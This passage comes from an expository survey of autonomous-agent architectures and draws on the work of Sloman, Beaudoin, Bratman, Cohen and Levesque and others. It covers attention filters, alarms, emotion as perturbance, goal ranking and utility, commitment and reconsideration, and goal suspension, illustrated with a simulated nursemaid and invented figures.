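| Baby 5 has 10 per cent of its charge left | 2 | 3 | Blocked |
| Baby 2 is sitting 2 metres from a ditch | 6 | 3 | Interrupts, and the threshold rises to 7 |
| Baby 9 is 3 metres from another ditch and moving towards it at half a metre per second | 4 | 7 | Blocked |
| Baby 9 is now 1.5 metres from the ditch | 8 | 7 | Interrupts |

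The filter correctly blocked the report about Baby 5, because Baby 5 could wait. But it should not have blocked the first report about Baby 9. Baby 9 had six seconds left, which was enough time for a nanny to save it, while Baby 2 was not even moving. When the second report got through, Baby 9 had three seconds left and no nanny could reach it in time.

A much lower threshold would have let the first report through, but the nursemaid would also have stopped for Baby 5 and every similar report, and might never have finished a plan. A better rule would help more. Dividing the baby's distance by its speed gives the time left, and takes hardly longer than the rule that failed. This rule would still make mistakes, since Baby 9 might stop or Baby 2 might start to crawl. Avoiding them would require predicting what each baby will do, and the rule would soon duplicate the work of management. Beaudoin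 and colleagues also allow different criteria for different objects and situations, so a designer could let through every report about a moving baby, however busy the nursemaid was.

### Alarms that rise with time

Baby 9 gets another chance at attention only because a nanny sends another report. In *Alarms*, Norman and Long describe a mechanism that does not need such reminders, designed for a simulated warehouse agent that often learns about a task long before the task should start. An alarm gives a goal a value that changes over time, and the agent considers the goal when the value reaches the threshold. Norman and Long call this value "intensity", although it serves the function of insistence.

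To set an alarm for a customer's order, the agent estimates when the order is due, how long it will take to prepare, how early it would make sense to begin, and how much it matters. The value peaks at the last moment when the agent could start and still finish on time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an order is due at five o'clock and takes an hour, so its alarm peaks at four. The order includes frozen food, which would spoil if the agent fetched it before two. If the value rises steadily from 0 at two o'clock to 8 at four, its value at *t* o'clock during that time is

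*I*(*t*) = 4(*t* − 2)

With a threshold of 4, the agent considers the order at three. If it is busier and the threshold is 6, it waits until half past three. With a threshold of 9, it ignores the order. Norman and Long accept this result because the height of the peak reflects the importance of the goal. They describe a hero who wants his lunch while the heroine lies on a railway track in front of a train. Both alarms are close to their peaks, but the peak for the rescue is much higher.

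An opportunity or a danger, such as a customer who arrives early, temporarily raises the value. Commitments make alarms go off sooner. If the agent has promised half an hour to another job, it evaluates the order's alarm as though it were half an hour later, so with a threshold of 4 it considers the order at half past two. Once the agent takes up a goal, the alarm drops and then builds again, which prompts the agent to check on the goal later.

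Norman and Long say they tested the mechanism, but they report only one worked example. A customer arrives early, the agent turns to the order, and its threshold rises. The agent's alarm for restocking the warehouse peaks at about time 35 but does not get its attention until time 50, after it has finished with the customer and the threshold has fallen. Norman's doctoral thesis, *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (1997), follows the simulation through most of a day. The worked example shows that the mechanism can behave as intended. Testing whether it helps would require comparing it with, for instance, a fixed threshold and counting the missed deadlines.

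Alarms work better for orders than for ditches. Setting an alarm takes thought, which is worthwhile if the agent has time to spare now and will be busy later. The nursemaid had no time to spare when the first report about Baby 9 arrived.

### The value of further thought

Decision theory offers a more principled way to decide what deserves thought. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each piece of thinking as an action with a value of its own:

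value of a computation = expected gain from a better choice − cost of the delay

Suppose the nursemaid can send either of two nannies to fetch Baby 2. In invented units, sending Nanny A is worth 8. Sending Nanny B is worth 10 if her route is clear and 5 if it is crowded, and the chance that it is clear is 40 per cent. The expected value of sending B is therefore

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7

so without further thought the nursemaid would send A. Five seconds of thought would settle whether B's route is clear. The nursemaid could then send B if it was and A if it was not, which has an expected value of

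0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8

The gain from thinking is 0.8. If each second of delay loses 0.1, the total loss is 0.5 and the nursemaid should think. If each second loses 0.3, the total loss is 1.5 and it should send A at once. If B could never be worth more than 7.5, thinking about her route would be pointless even if delay lost nothing, because it could not change the decision.

This calculation also takes time. If the nursemaid needed three seconds to estimate the probabilities and values, and lost 0.3 for each second of delay, it would lose 0.9 before discovering that it should not stop to think. It could first estimate whether the calculation was worth doing, but that estimate would take time too. To end the regress, the agent must at some point apply a rule without calculating whether it is worthwhile. Russell and Wefald used approximations, such as valuing a step of thought as if the agent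 would act immediately afterwards.

Rules for insistence can end the regress in the same way. Before any baby is in danger, a designer could work out the value of thinking and choose quick rules that approximate it. Beaudoin and Sloman want the nursemaid to use a similar short cut. If a signal is very urgent and important, the nursemaid should not stop to estimate how long planning will take, because it could spend that time planning. But the decision-theoretic calculation needs a common scale for all costs and benefits, and they deny that people always have one.

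### Taking the limits away

Removing the limits one at a time shows what each contributes to the definition of autonomous agency. If the nursemaid could think about everything at once and without delay, while the nursery stayed the same, interruptions would not disrupt its other thinking. It would not need an attention filter, and it would have considered Baby 9 in time. But if the only nanny within reach were in the infirmary, the nursemaid would still have to choose between a baby at the ditch and three patients. It would also have to change its plans when the babies did something unexpected.

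If the nursemaid could also foresee everything, it could make one plan and never revise it. The plan would still have to put some babies ahead of others whenever there were too few nannies.

A nursemaid with as many nannies as it likes but only its original capacity for thought would need the filter as much as before, because it could not work out instructions for all of them at once. Even unlimited resources of every kind would leave some conflicts. The dinner guest who loves veal but believes eating it is wrong cannot satisfy both motivators, however much time, knowledge and money she has.

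"Limited resources" therefore covers several conditions that explain different parts of the architecture. Limited thinking capacity makes the filter necessary, ignorance makes it necessary to revise plans, and physical limits account for much of the need to rank goals and postpone some. The nursemaid would still be autonomous if it acquired an unlimited mind, since it would still generate and manage its own goals, and with fewer mistakes. The definition therefore makes more sense if it requires an agent to manage its motivators even when resources are short, rather than requiring that resources be short. For example, a program that needed a week to consider each new goal would not meet this requirement in a nursery.

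In *Bounded Agency*, the philosopher Millgram (2019) warns against treating limited agents as defective versions of an ideal one. He thinks the central feature of agency is staying on course despite obstacles, distractions and reasons to do something else. He describes a friend who has decided to keep one day a week free, although every task on her list comes with a convincing reason to do it. If she gave in to each reason, she would never have a day off, so in effect she needs a high threshold for work.

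Millgram argues that what keeps an agent on course depends on its environment. Someone who relies on plans does well where other people's plans are stable, but not in a failed state where nobody can plan. Someone who relies on what feels good can find new goals when the old ones become irrelevant, but is vulnerable to addiction. An ideal agent would have to stay on course everywhere, so it would sometimes have to change its whole way of making decisions. Millgram doubts that this idea is coherent. If an agent cares about a project because it desires the result, it is unclear why it would still care once it stopped acting on desires. He would rather study the different kinds of bounded agent one by one, as botanists once studied plants.

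Millgram's view fits the attention filter well, since a threshold that suits a quiet nursery may be disastrous in an epidemic. It also counts against using the value of computation as a universal standard, because he thinks hardly anyone has preferences consistent enough for the calculation. But an unlimited agent can still be a useful benchmark for a particular task. Comparing the nursemaid with one that could think about everything at once shows that Baby 9 died because of the filter, and doing so doesn't require a theory of ideal agency.

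### Perturbance

The report about Baby 2 interrupts the nursemaid, but it does not cause perturbance, because the nursemaid can deal with the problem and return to what it was doing. Perturbance would occur if the nursemaid decided to leave Baby 5's battery until later, then tried to ignore reports about it but couldn't. The reports would keep getting through the filter, and each time the nursemaid would lose its place in another plan.

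The attention filter has to be fast, so it will sometimes be wrong, and it may let through a motivator that management has already rejected or postponed. Sloman and Croucher had such states in mind in 1981 when they argued that robots would have emotions. Giving meta-management complete control would create a different problem, because an agent that could shut out everything it had decided to ignore would also miss evidence that its decision had become a mistake.

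Sloman and Croucher compared this to thrashing, in which a computer's operating system has too many tasks for its resources and spends its time switching between them.

In *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, Sloman (2004) stresses that the argument shows only that such states are possible. A good design could make them rare. Norman and Long's alarms drop after the agent takes up a goal, and a similar drop after the agent postpones a goal would reduce repeated interruptions. But if the drop were permanent, the nursemaid would never learn that Baby 5's battery was almost empty.

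Perturbance includes more than interruption. Beaudoin and colleagues point out that Simon identified emotions with interruptions of a central processor, whereas they think a motivator can also use up some of an agent's capacity or change how it thinks. For example, a student waiting for a medical result may keep reading but take in less.

### Grief

Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996), in *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, used perturbance to explain grief. They start from an *attachment structure*, which includes the motivators, motivator generators, rules for insistence and plans that a person builds up around someone she loves. When the loved one dies, many goals in the structure become impossible to achieve, but the mechanisms that create them remain.

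A man whose wife has died after thirty years of marriage may start to make two cups of tea at five o'clock, or hear a joke and want to tell it to her. He knows that she is dead, so he gives up each goal as soon as he thinks about it. But his motivator generators still respond to the time of day and to the joke, and his rules for insistence still treat anything to do with her as important, so similar goals keep coming to mind. Beaudoin and colleagues explain that dismantling the attachment structure requires a lot of thinking about the loss, which can itself prolong the perturbance. They suggest that the early, obsessive phase of romantic love involves the opposite process, in which such a structure forms.

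Grief can last for months without being continuous. Sloman treats it as a disposition that becomes active when something reminds the mourner of the loss, or when other things stop holding the mourner's attention. This would explain why a widower might get through a busy day at work and then be unable to think of anything but his loss at night. Beaudoin's *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?* extends the account to the loss of things as well as people.

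A case study illustrates the 1996 analysis but does not test it against a rival explanation. *More about the significance of mental perturbance* quotes a commentary by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who credits Wright and colleagues with showing how grief is possible, in "potentially testable" terms. One test might be to track the mourner's reminders over time. If he has to relearn each habit separately, he might stop reaching for the second teacup months before he stops saving up jokes. If grief were a single feeling that gradually faded, its effects should decline more evenly.

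Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, criticised the notion of perturbance and objected that the paper reduces the role of grief to a need for cognitive reorganisation, neglecting its other possible functions. A widower, for instance, might want to keep grieving because he would feel disloyal if he stopped. In their *Response to the Commentaries* (1996), Wright and colleagues acknowledged that their architecture would have to accommodate the phenomena their critics had raised, and accepted the challenge of showing later that it could.

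### By-product or component?

A more basic objection is that emotion should be part of the design. In *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, a report from IBM Research, Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002) praise Sloman's architecture but consider it incomplete without an emotion mechanism. They want it to coordinate the layers, help the agent respond to new situations, give meaning to the agent's experiences, and help the agent acquire goals through learning. Their proposal relies mainly on two quantities. Valence marks a state or experience as good or bad, and arousal controls how strongly emotion affects the system, for example by narrowing attention.

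Alvarado and colleagues argue on engineering grounds that without such a mechanism, designers would have to anticipate every conflict between processes and specify a response to each. They also cite psychological evidence. Brain injuries that impair emotion also impair judgement, and experiments that change people's emotional states affect their memory, perception and attention. Positive emotion in particular helps people learn and solve problems. Alvarado and colleagues think a theory based on alarms and conflicts over resources cannot easily explain this benefit.

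Sloman rejects the inference from brain injuries that intelligence needs emotion. If damage impairs both, they may depend on the same mechanism without either depending on the other. In a computer, a failing power supply might affect both the screen and the disk, but the disk does not need the screen. He also thinks people often use "emotion" too broadly. Intelligent action needs motives and preferences, but calling them emotions makes the claim that intelligence needs emotion trivial.

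Sloman's reply weakens the argument from brain injuries but not the argument from experiments showing that emotional states affect thinking. Perturbance is also compatible with those experiments, because a by-product can have effects. Thrashing, for example, slows a computer down even though nobody designed the computer to thrash. Alvarado and colleagues are mistaken if they think that calling emotion a by-product means it cannot influence thought.

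The two designs also overlap. H-CogAff, the architecture that Beaudoin and colleagues use, has alarms of a different kind from Norman and Long's. They are fast signals that affect the whole system, for instance by making the agent more vigilant. A threshold that rises with the agent's workload also narrows attention, which is part of what Alvarado and colleagues want from arousal. The remaining disagreement is whether an agent needs a more general mechanism, especially one that explains the benefits of positive emotion. Engineers could investigate this by building the same agent with and without valence and arousal and comparing how well each learned to handle unfamiliar problems.

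### Is a grieving person less autonomous?

Grief impairs some of the abilities that define autonomous agency more than others. A widower may know that his tax return is urgent but be unable to keep his mind on it, so he has trouble pursuing the goal he has ranked first. He also can't put aside his thoughts about his wife when he decides to. But he can still form new goals, such as visiting his sister, and judge which ones matter.

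Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy as all or nothing, so they would consider him as autonomous as ever because he still has motivations that generate goals. If autonomy comes in degrees and includes control over one's own attention, he has less of it for a while. The second view describes his situation better because it explains what he has lost and why he may want help with his taxes. Having less autonomy does not mean that anyone else should decide his goals.

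Losing control of one's attention need not be unwelcome, either. In a commentary on the paper on grief, the philosopher Dan Lloyd describes watching his one-year-old daughter play with a cabinet door as he wrote. He imagined losing someone he loved, felt a pang of love for her, and stopped thinking about the paper. By the standards of Wright and colleagues, this was a perturbance. Yet the motivator that interrupted him was his love for his daughter, and he might well have judged it more important than the commentary if he had compared them.

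Grief also changes the widower's motivators. By the time he makes one cup of tea without thinking about it, he has lost a goal he could no longer achieve. The definition requires an autonomous agent to be able to revise its motivators, but much of this change happens without his deciding it, and some may happen against his will. Whether it counts as the required kind of revision depends on how much of the process he must direct himself.

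## Ranking competing goals

A goal gets past the attention filter based on only a quick, fallible estimate. In Beaudoin and Sloman's model, management processes then assess its importance, urgency, cost and opportunity more carefully, usually by comparing it with the agent's other goals.

Suppose that at a quarter to five a student wants to catch the five o'clock train to visit a friend, but also has an essay due that day that needs two more hours of work. The essay matters more to her than the visit. The urgency of the train is terminal, because if she misses it she loses the whole visit. She would lose five points for handing the essay in a day late, so its urgency is gradual. She may sensibly catch the train, since the essay suffers less from waiting. The case for leaving would be stronger still if the essay's importance were only derivative, as a means of passing the course, and she could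 pass without it.

The demands of a goal include the time she would spend planning and the other goals she would have to give up. An opportunity is a situation that reduces these demands for one or more goals. For example, she can finish the essay on board if the train has tables. A goal can temporarily move ahead of others because its demands have fallen, and Beaudoin and Sloman add that it can also fall behind because a rival goal's demands have fallen. They contrast this with Prolog, a programming language that processes goals in the order it finds them. Without extra control mechanisms, a Prolog program has no way to reject a goal for taking too long.

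*Autonomous Goal Selection Operation for Agent Based Architectures*, by Kondrakunta and Cox, describes an agent that has more goals than it can pursue at once and selects among them by estimating the trade-off between performance gains and resource use. A simple version would divide each goal's gain by the time it requires. This would favour goals that can be achieved quickly, but it would ignore how long each goal can wait.

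### One nanny, three problems

Suppose the nursemaid has only one free nanny and three goals. The figures are invented, and each rescue must be complete by its deadline.

| Goal | Nanny's time | Deadline | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge Baby 5 | 6 minutes | 15 minutes | 12 if Baby 5 dies |
| Carry Baby 2 away from a ditch | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 8 if Baby 2 dies |
| Isolate a thug | 3 minutes | None | 0.5 for each minute until the thug is alone |

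Saving Baby 5 is the most important goal because failure would lose the most. The results depend on the order, and the nanny skips any rescue that has come too late:

| Order | Deaths | Thug isolated after | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby 5, thug | Baby 2 | 9 minutes | 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 |
| Thug, Baby 5 | Baby 2 | 3 minutes | 8 + 1.5 = 9.5 |
| Baby 2, Baby 5, thug | None | 11 minutes | 5.5 |
| Baby 2, thug, Baby 5 | None | 5 minutes | 2.5 |

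Starting with the most important goal gives the worst result in the table. In the best schedule, the nanny attends to Baby 5 last and finishes after eleven minutes, with four minutes to spare.

But the nursemaid should not always deal with the most urgent problem first. If Baby 5's battery would last only seven minutes, the nursemaid could not save both babies, because the two rescues take eight minutes. Starting with Baby 2 would then lose 12 for Baby 5 and 2.5 for the thug, a total of 14.5. Starting with Baby 5 would lose 12.5, as before. Going by deadlines works while the nursemaid can meet them all, but when it cannot, it has to compare what it would lose by missing each one.

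### What to think about next

The nursemaid needs to schedule its own thinking separately from the nanny's actions. Moving Baby 2 needs almost no planning, because Beaudoin and Sloman give the nursemaid a stock response to such reports, which is to have a nanny carry the baby to the centre of the area. Isolating a thug may require emptying an area first, which takes thought. The nursemaid should therefore send the nanny to Baby 2 immediately and plan how to isolate the thug while the nanny is walking.

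Beaudoin and Sloman's scenario has a similar division of labour. The nursemaid has just relieved some overcrowding and is considering a baby with a low battery when it realises that an older baby is missing. It asks each nanny for a view of its area. While it waits, it orders a nanny to take the baby with the low battery to the recharge point and has another baby moved out so that the area doesn't become too crowded. Nobody has found the missing baby yet, so the nursemaid sends a nanny to the one section it hasn't checked. Throughout, it overlooks a second baby with a low battery.

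The search was the more pressing goal, but for a while it needed only the nannies' eyes, so the nursemaid could think about something else. Deliberation scheduling, the choice of what to think about, therefore depends on how much thought a goal still needs and whether more thought could change the decision. Beaudoin and Sloman want this choice to be made while goals are still being assessed, so that even a partial assessment can affect it.

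### The case against a single scale

Some of these choices do not depend on the invented losses. Saving Baby 2, then isolating the thug, then recharging Baby 5 is better in every respect than starting with Baby 5, since nobody dies and the thug is alone sooner. But someone who prefers that schedule to isolating the thug first must judge that Baby 2's life matters more than two extra minutes of hitting. With the seven-minute battery, the nursemaid must also compare one baby's life with another's. Its preference for older, faster and healthier babies does not rank these two if Baby 5 is older and Baby 2 is healthier.

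Beaudoin and Sloman think that people often have no common scale for comparing their goals. In their example, even if a woman could score one goal for health and another for friendship, the two scores would be on different scales. She may therefore have only a partial order, in which she ranks some pairs of goals and not others, and the order may change with the context. Beaudoin and Sloman also argue that a common scale would make people's rankings transitive, so that anyone who preferred *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* would prefer *A* to *C*. They say that such transitivity is "contrary to the facts", but cite no experiments.

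The argument that separate scales produce a partial order also needs the premise that the woman has no other way to compare some pairs of goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains that two things can lack a common unit of measurement and still be comparable. The woman may be sure that visiting a dying friend matters more than one session at the gym without being able to measure how much more.

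Some psychologists and philosophers think that the mind does have a common scale. Carruthers writes in *On Valence* that researchers increasingly regard affective valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state, as the common currency of intuitive decisions in humans and other animals. *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) argues that there must be a mechanism that can weigh any behaviour against any alternative. Something must determine what a person does when she can do only one of two things, but it could be a fixed order of priority or a random choice. Valence is a better candidate for a common scale because it has a psychological role of its own. But the claim about valence concerns intuitive decisions, so it may not apply to Beaudoin and Sloman's committee member, who rejects a proposal because he recognises unjustified discrimination in it.

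### What a utility number requires

A utility theorist can reply that the agent does not need to start with a common scale. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to construct one from preferences among options, including gambles. The preferences must meet the four conditions that Bowling and colleagues later used for reward, namely completeness (the agent can compare any two options), transitivity, independence (adding the same chance of a third option to both makes no difference) and continuity. Continuity makes it possible to construct the scale because it guarantees that if the agent prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is as good as *B*.

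There is then a function *u* such that the agent prefers *A* to *B* exactly when

E[*u*(*A*)] > E[*u*(*B*)]

The nursemaid's utilities can be set on a scale where the outcome in which both babies live is 1 and the outcome in which both die is 0. The utility of saving only one baby is found from the gamble between those two outcomes that the nursemaid would consider exactly as good. If saving only Baby 5 is as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance that both live, it has a utility of 0.6. If saving only Baby 2 is as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance that both live, it has a utility of 0.4. These are the same preferences as before, because saving Baby 5 avoids 12 of a possible loss of 20, which is 60 per cent.

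On this account, utility summarises a set of preferences and need not measure anything that health and friendship have in common. The theorist can therefore accept that health and friendship are independent standards but deny that this prevents an overall ranking. Beaudoin and Sloman deny that people's preferences are complete or transitive. If the theorist claims only that a rational agent's preferences would meet the four conditions, both sides could be right, since people may not be fully rational in this sense. They would still disagree about whether to design an agent that meets the conditions.

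### Cycles and gaps

The usual argument for transitivity is the *money pump*. Suppose a woman is choosing between a hike, a dinner and a night shift, and ranks them differently by three standards:

| | Health | Friendships | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Hike | Dinner | Night shift |
| Middle | Dinner | Night shift | Hike |
| Worst | Night shift | Hike | Dinner |

She prefers whichever of two plans is better by at least two standards. She therefore prefers the hike to the dinner, the dinner to the night shift, and the night shift to the hike. If she has planned the dinner, she would pay a pound to switch to the hike, another to switch to the night shift, and a third to switch back to the dinner. She would then have her original plan and three pounds less, and the same preferences would lead her to repeat the switches.

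She could notice the pattern, which is the kind of problem meta-management exists to detect, and refuse to pay. But refusing would go against one of her preferences, so she would need something besides those preferences to guide her. A cycle can also be harmful when nobody is trying to exploit it. A nursemaid with cyclic preferences among three rescues might keep redirecting a nanny until it was too late for all three.

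A ranking can be incomplete without being cyclic. If the woman judged the plans only by health and friendships and had no way to combine the two, she would rank the dinner above the night shift, because it is better by both standards, but she could not rank the hike against either. She would have no reason to pay to switch between plans she cannot rank.

She could still make a series of exchanges that leaves her worse off. Suppose she has a hike with a free lunch and cannot rank it against the dinner, so she agrees to swap. She cannot rank the dinner against a hike without lunch either, so she agrees to swap again and ends up with the hike but no lunch. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up and refusing anything worse. This policy does not violate any of her preferences, so the money pump is a better argument against cycles than against gaps.

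Beaudoin and Sloman's example of health and friendship supports only the claim that some pairs of options can't be compared. That claim is enough for their conclusion, because if each option had a single number, every pair could be compared. To show that someone's preferences are cyclic, an experimenter would have to offer her the same pairs several times, since she might have changed her mind between choices.

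Some philosophers also doubt that every cycle is a mistake. *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* discusses Larry Temkin's work on intransitivity and on "essentially comparative" value, the idea that an option's value can depend on what we compare it with. If the relevant considerations change from pair to pair, the three comparisons need not combine into one ranking. That would make cycles more reasonable, but the woman would still lose money.

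### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in some hard comparisons the two options are *on a par*, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose the woman cannot say that either the hike or the dinner is better. If they were equally good, adding a free lunch to the hike should make it better than the dinner. If she still cannot say that the hike is better, it seems that they were not equal.

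For Chang, parity is a positive relation in addition to better, worse and equal, so the woman has compared the two plans successfully. Parity is therefore different from a gap, although the essay on longtermism calls such options "genuinely incommensurable". A critic could reply that one plan is better and the woman does not know which, or that "better" is too vague to settle such close cases. If Chang is right, a utility function cannot represent parity, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

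### Motive comparators

Sloman's alternative to a common scale is the *motive comparator*, a rule or mechanism that ranks motivators. *Motives, Mechanisms, and Emotions* (Sloman, 1990) describes two uses for comparators, in a passage quoted in *Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* (2002). One comparator might choose the cheaper of two subgoals. Another might put saving life ahead of every other goal without measuring the goals on a common scale. The priorities in BOID also order motivators directly.

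A strict "life first" rule can be complete and transitive, but it violates continuity because no other benefit can justify even the smallest chance of losing a life. It resembles what the philosopher James Griffin calls "trumping", in which any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. If the nursemaid applied the rule to risks as well as certain deaths, it could never isolate a thug just to make the nursery quieter as long as a nanny could make some baby even slightly safer. Griffin's weaker notion of "discontinuity", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, gives one value absolute priority only once there is enough of the other. A designer could let safety outrank extra play space once the babies had enough.

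Comparators can also rank reasons. *Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Someone who wants to buy impressionist paintings has a reason to fly to Paris at the weekend. If he has promised to spend the weekend at the beach with his family, the promise excludes that reason, so he does not have to weigh the paintings against the beach.

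But according to the paper, he may also reconsider if he learns that the paintings will be very cheap. If a low enough price can override the promise, he must be weighing the two after all, at least when the stakes are high. The promise would then spare him the comparison only in ordinary cases, which is still useful to an agent with little time.

Comparators may also fail to rank two goals. "Life first" ranks both babies above the thug but does not rank one baby above the other, and the preference for older and healthier babies does not help if one is older and the other healthier. Sloman accepts that there "need not be any optimal resolution of a conflict". The nursemaid can look for an option that serves both goals, such as borrowing the nanny from the infirmary, ask for more information if there is time, or favour the choice that is easier to reverse. If none of this helps, it can pick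 a baby at random, which is better than losing both while it searches for a reason. It would then have to keep to its choice, because a nanny that turned round at every new report might reach neither baby in time.

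## Commitment, suspension and abandonment

Once the nursemaid has chosen which baby to save, it has to keep to its choice. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around the need for such commitment in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. He argued that real agents need intentions partly because they do not have time to work out the best action from scratch at every moment.

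Suppose a woman decides to fly to Lisbon on Friday to visit her sister. In *GROVE*, a thesis on how software agents revise their intentions, Leask explains Bratman's view that an intention like hers resists reconsideration, so she does not ask herself every morning whether to go. It also acts as a "filter of admissibility", so when a friend invites her to dinner in London on Friday, she can decline without weighing the dinner against the trip. Finally, the intention gives her something to plan for. She has to book a flight soon but can choose restaurants when she arrives, so she avoids planning for situations that may never occur.

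Bratman's filter differs from the attention filter, which blocks goals that are not insistent enough. The dinner invitation may get the woman's full attention and still be inadmissible, because she cannot be in two cities at once.

A filter that excluded every incompatible option would be dangerous. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack therefore added an override, which lets an agent consider certain options even though they conflict with its plans. An invitation to dinner would not trigger the woman's override, but a call from a hospital about her father would. Any such rule will sometimes make her reconsider for nothing, and sometimes make her keep to a plan she would have changed on reflection. Bratman and colleagues judge the rule by how well it works over many cases, so she can be rational in keeping to her plan even when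 reconsidering would have led to something better.

### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), made the idea of commitment precise by stating when an agent may drop a goal. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. In slightly simplified notation, an agent *x* has a persistent goal *p* when

P-Goal(*x*, *p*) = Goal(*x*, later *p*) ∧ Bel(*x*, not *p*) ∧ Before(Bel(*x*, *p*) ∨ Bel(*x*, never *p*), ¬Goal(*x*, later *p*))

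The agent wants *p* to be true later and believes that it is not true now. Under the last clause, she must come to believe either that *p* is true or that it never will be before she gives up the goal.

The definition solves a puzzle that the computer scientist Drew McDermott posed about Little Nell, a heroine tied to a railway track. A robot plans to rescue her and predicts that the plan will work. It concludes that Nell will be safe, so it sees no problem left to solve, drops the goal and leaves her on the track. If the goal is persistent, the robot cannot drop it as achieved until it believes that Nell is already safe.

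Leask's example of a Mars rover shows both permitted reasons for dropping a goal, that it is impossible or that it has been achieved. The rover intends to collect a rock but gives up when it finds that the rock is the tip of an enormous boulder. Later its wheels slip and another rock falls into the collection bin by accident. The rover's plan has failed, but its goal is achieved, so it should not pick the rock up and deposit it again. When a third rock falls on the ground, the rover still has the goal of depositing it but needs a new plan.

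These rules can make an agent keep a goal for too long. If the woman's sister decides to spend Friday in London, the woman no longer has any reason to fly to Lisbon. But if the flight is a persistent goal, she still has to go, because the flight is still possible and she has not yet taken it. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) calls such an agent "fanatically committed" to its intentions.

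Cohen and Levesque solve this problem by making the goal relative to a further condition *q*. The agent may then also drop *p* if she comes to believe that *q* is false. If *q* is "my sister will be in Lisbon on Friday", the woman can cancel her flight when she comes to believe that her sister won't be there. Castelfranchi's definition of goal adoption uses the same device, with *q* as the belief that somebody else wants *p*.

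How well the relativised version works depends on the choice of *q*. The woman might also want to cancel if she fell ill or the fare tripled. If *q* covers every such possibility, she has to keep checking all of them, which commitment was supposed to spare her. If *q* is "I have nothing better to do", almost any attractive invitation can end the commitment. Cohen and Levesque's definition therefore needs something like Bratman's override to determine which changes deserve attention.

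*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) addresses other objections, raised by the computer scientist Munindar Singh. One is that an agent cannot intend the same action twice in a row. She can have a persistent goal only if she believes that its content is not yet true, but if she has just turned a screw, she believes that she has turned it. Singh also argued that, under the theory, an agent's goals must come about even if she does nothing to achieve them. Creel tries to repair the theory by adding a notion of expectation. He notes that, despite these faults, the theory had already proved useful in industrial robotics and in programs that work as teams.

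### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider is partly an empirical question. To investigate it, Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing The Tileworld*, created an adjustable simulated robot and an adjustable world that changes unpredictably. They expected the best strategy to depend on the world.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this in a simplified Tileworld. Their agent moved around a grid with obstacles and scored points by reaching holes, which appeared and disappeared. They measured its effectiveness as its score divided by the total value of the holes that had appeared. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how many steps the agent took before it reconsidered. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered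 at every opportunity.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed fast, cautious agents could do better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or that a better one had appeared. The time needed for planning also affected the result.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why. An agent always has a hole ten steps away, takes one step a second, and heads for a new hole as soon as it reaches one or gives up. A bold agent discovers only on arrival whether its hole is still there. A cautious agent checks after every step and gives up if the hole has gone, but the checks lengthen a full trip from ten seconds to *T* seconds. If the hole has a chance *λ* of vanishing in each second, the average number of holes that each agent reaches per second is

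bold: (1 − *λ*)<sup>10</sup> / 10

cautious: *λ*(1 − *λ*)<sup>*T*</sup> / (1 − (1 − *λ*)<sup>*T*</sup>)

The table gives the results per 100 seconds, with *T* at 11 for quick checks and 15 for slow ones.

| Chance of vanishing each second | Bold | Cautious, 0.1-second checks | Cautious, 0.5-second checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.0 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| 10 per cent | 3.5 | 4.6 | 2.6 |

With quick checks, the cautious agent does slightly worse in the slow world and clearly better in the fast one. With slow checks, it does worse in both, because the trip takes longer and a hole is more likely to vanish along the way.

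An agent can also follow a policy between these extremes. Kinny and Georgeff tested agents that broke off a plan only in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for, which is close to Bratman's override. The nursemaid could use a different policy for each type of goal, checking often on a baby crawling towards a ditch but seldom on one sitting at the recharge point.

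Tileworld is less informative about goals that an agent values for their own sake. Every hole is a means to points, so an agent that gives one up loses only the points and the time it has spent. Kinny and Georgeff's results therefore concern how long an agent should keep a derived goal while its top-level goal stays the same.

### Keeping a goal without pursuing it

An agent that stops working on a goal has not necessarily abandoned it. In her Caltech thesis, *Building agency*, Aenugu (2027) distinguishes sustaining a goal, interrupting it with the intention of returning, and quitting altogether. She thinks people constantly interrupt their long-term goals but rarely quit them. For instance, someone stuck on a mathematical problem may leave it until the next day, and someone writing a report may stop for lunch.

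In the goal life cycle of Harland and colleagues, suspension is a separate state with its own rules. Their 2014 paper was the first to specify what suspending and aborting mean for all the common types of goal. The table gives a simplified version of the life cycle for achievement goals. A *pending* goal has no plan yet, while an *active* goal has one that the agent can carry out.

| Transition | From | To | When |
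|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Pending | Active | The agent decides to pursue the goal and selects a plan |
| Suspend | Active | Suspended | The goal conflicts with another or has to wait |
| Resume | Suspended | Active, or pending if it needs a new plan | The reason for waiting has gone |
| Drop | Any state | Ended | The goal has succeeded or failed |
| Abort | Any state | Ended | The agent decides to stop, and cleans up first |

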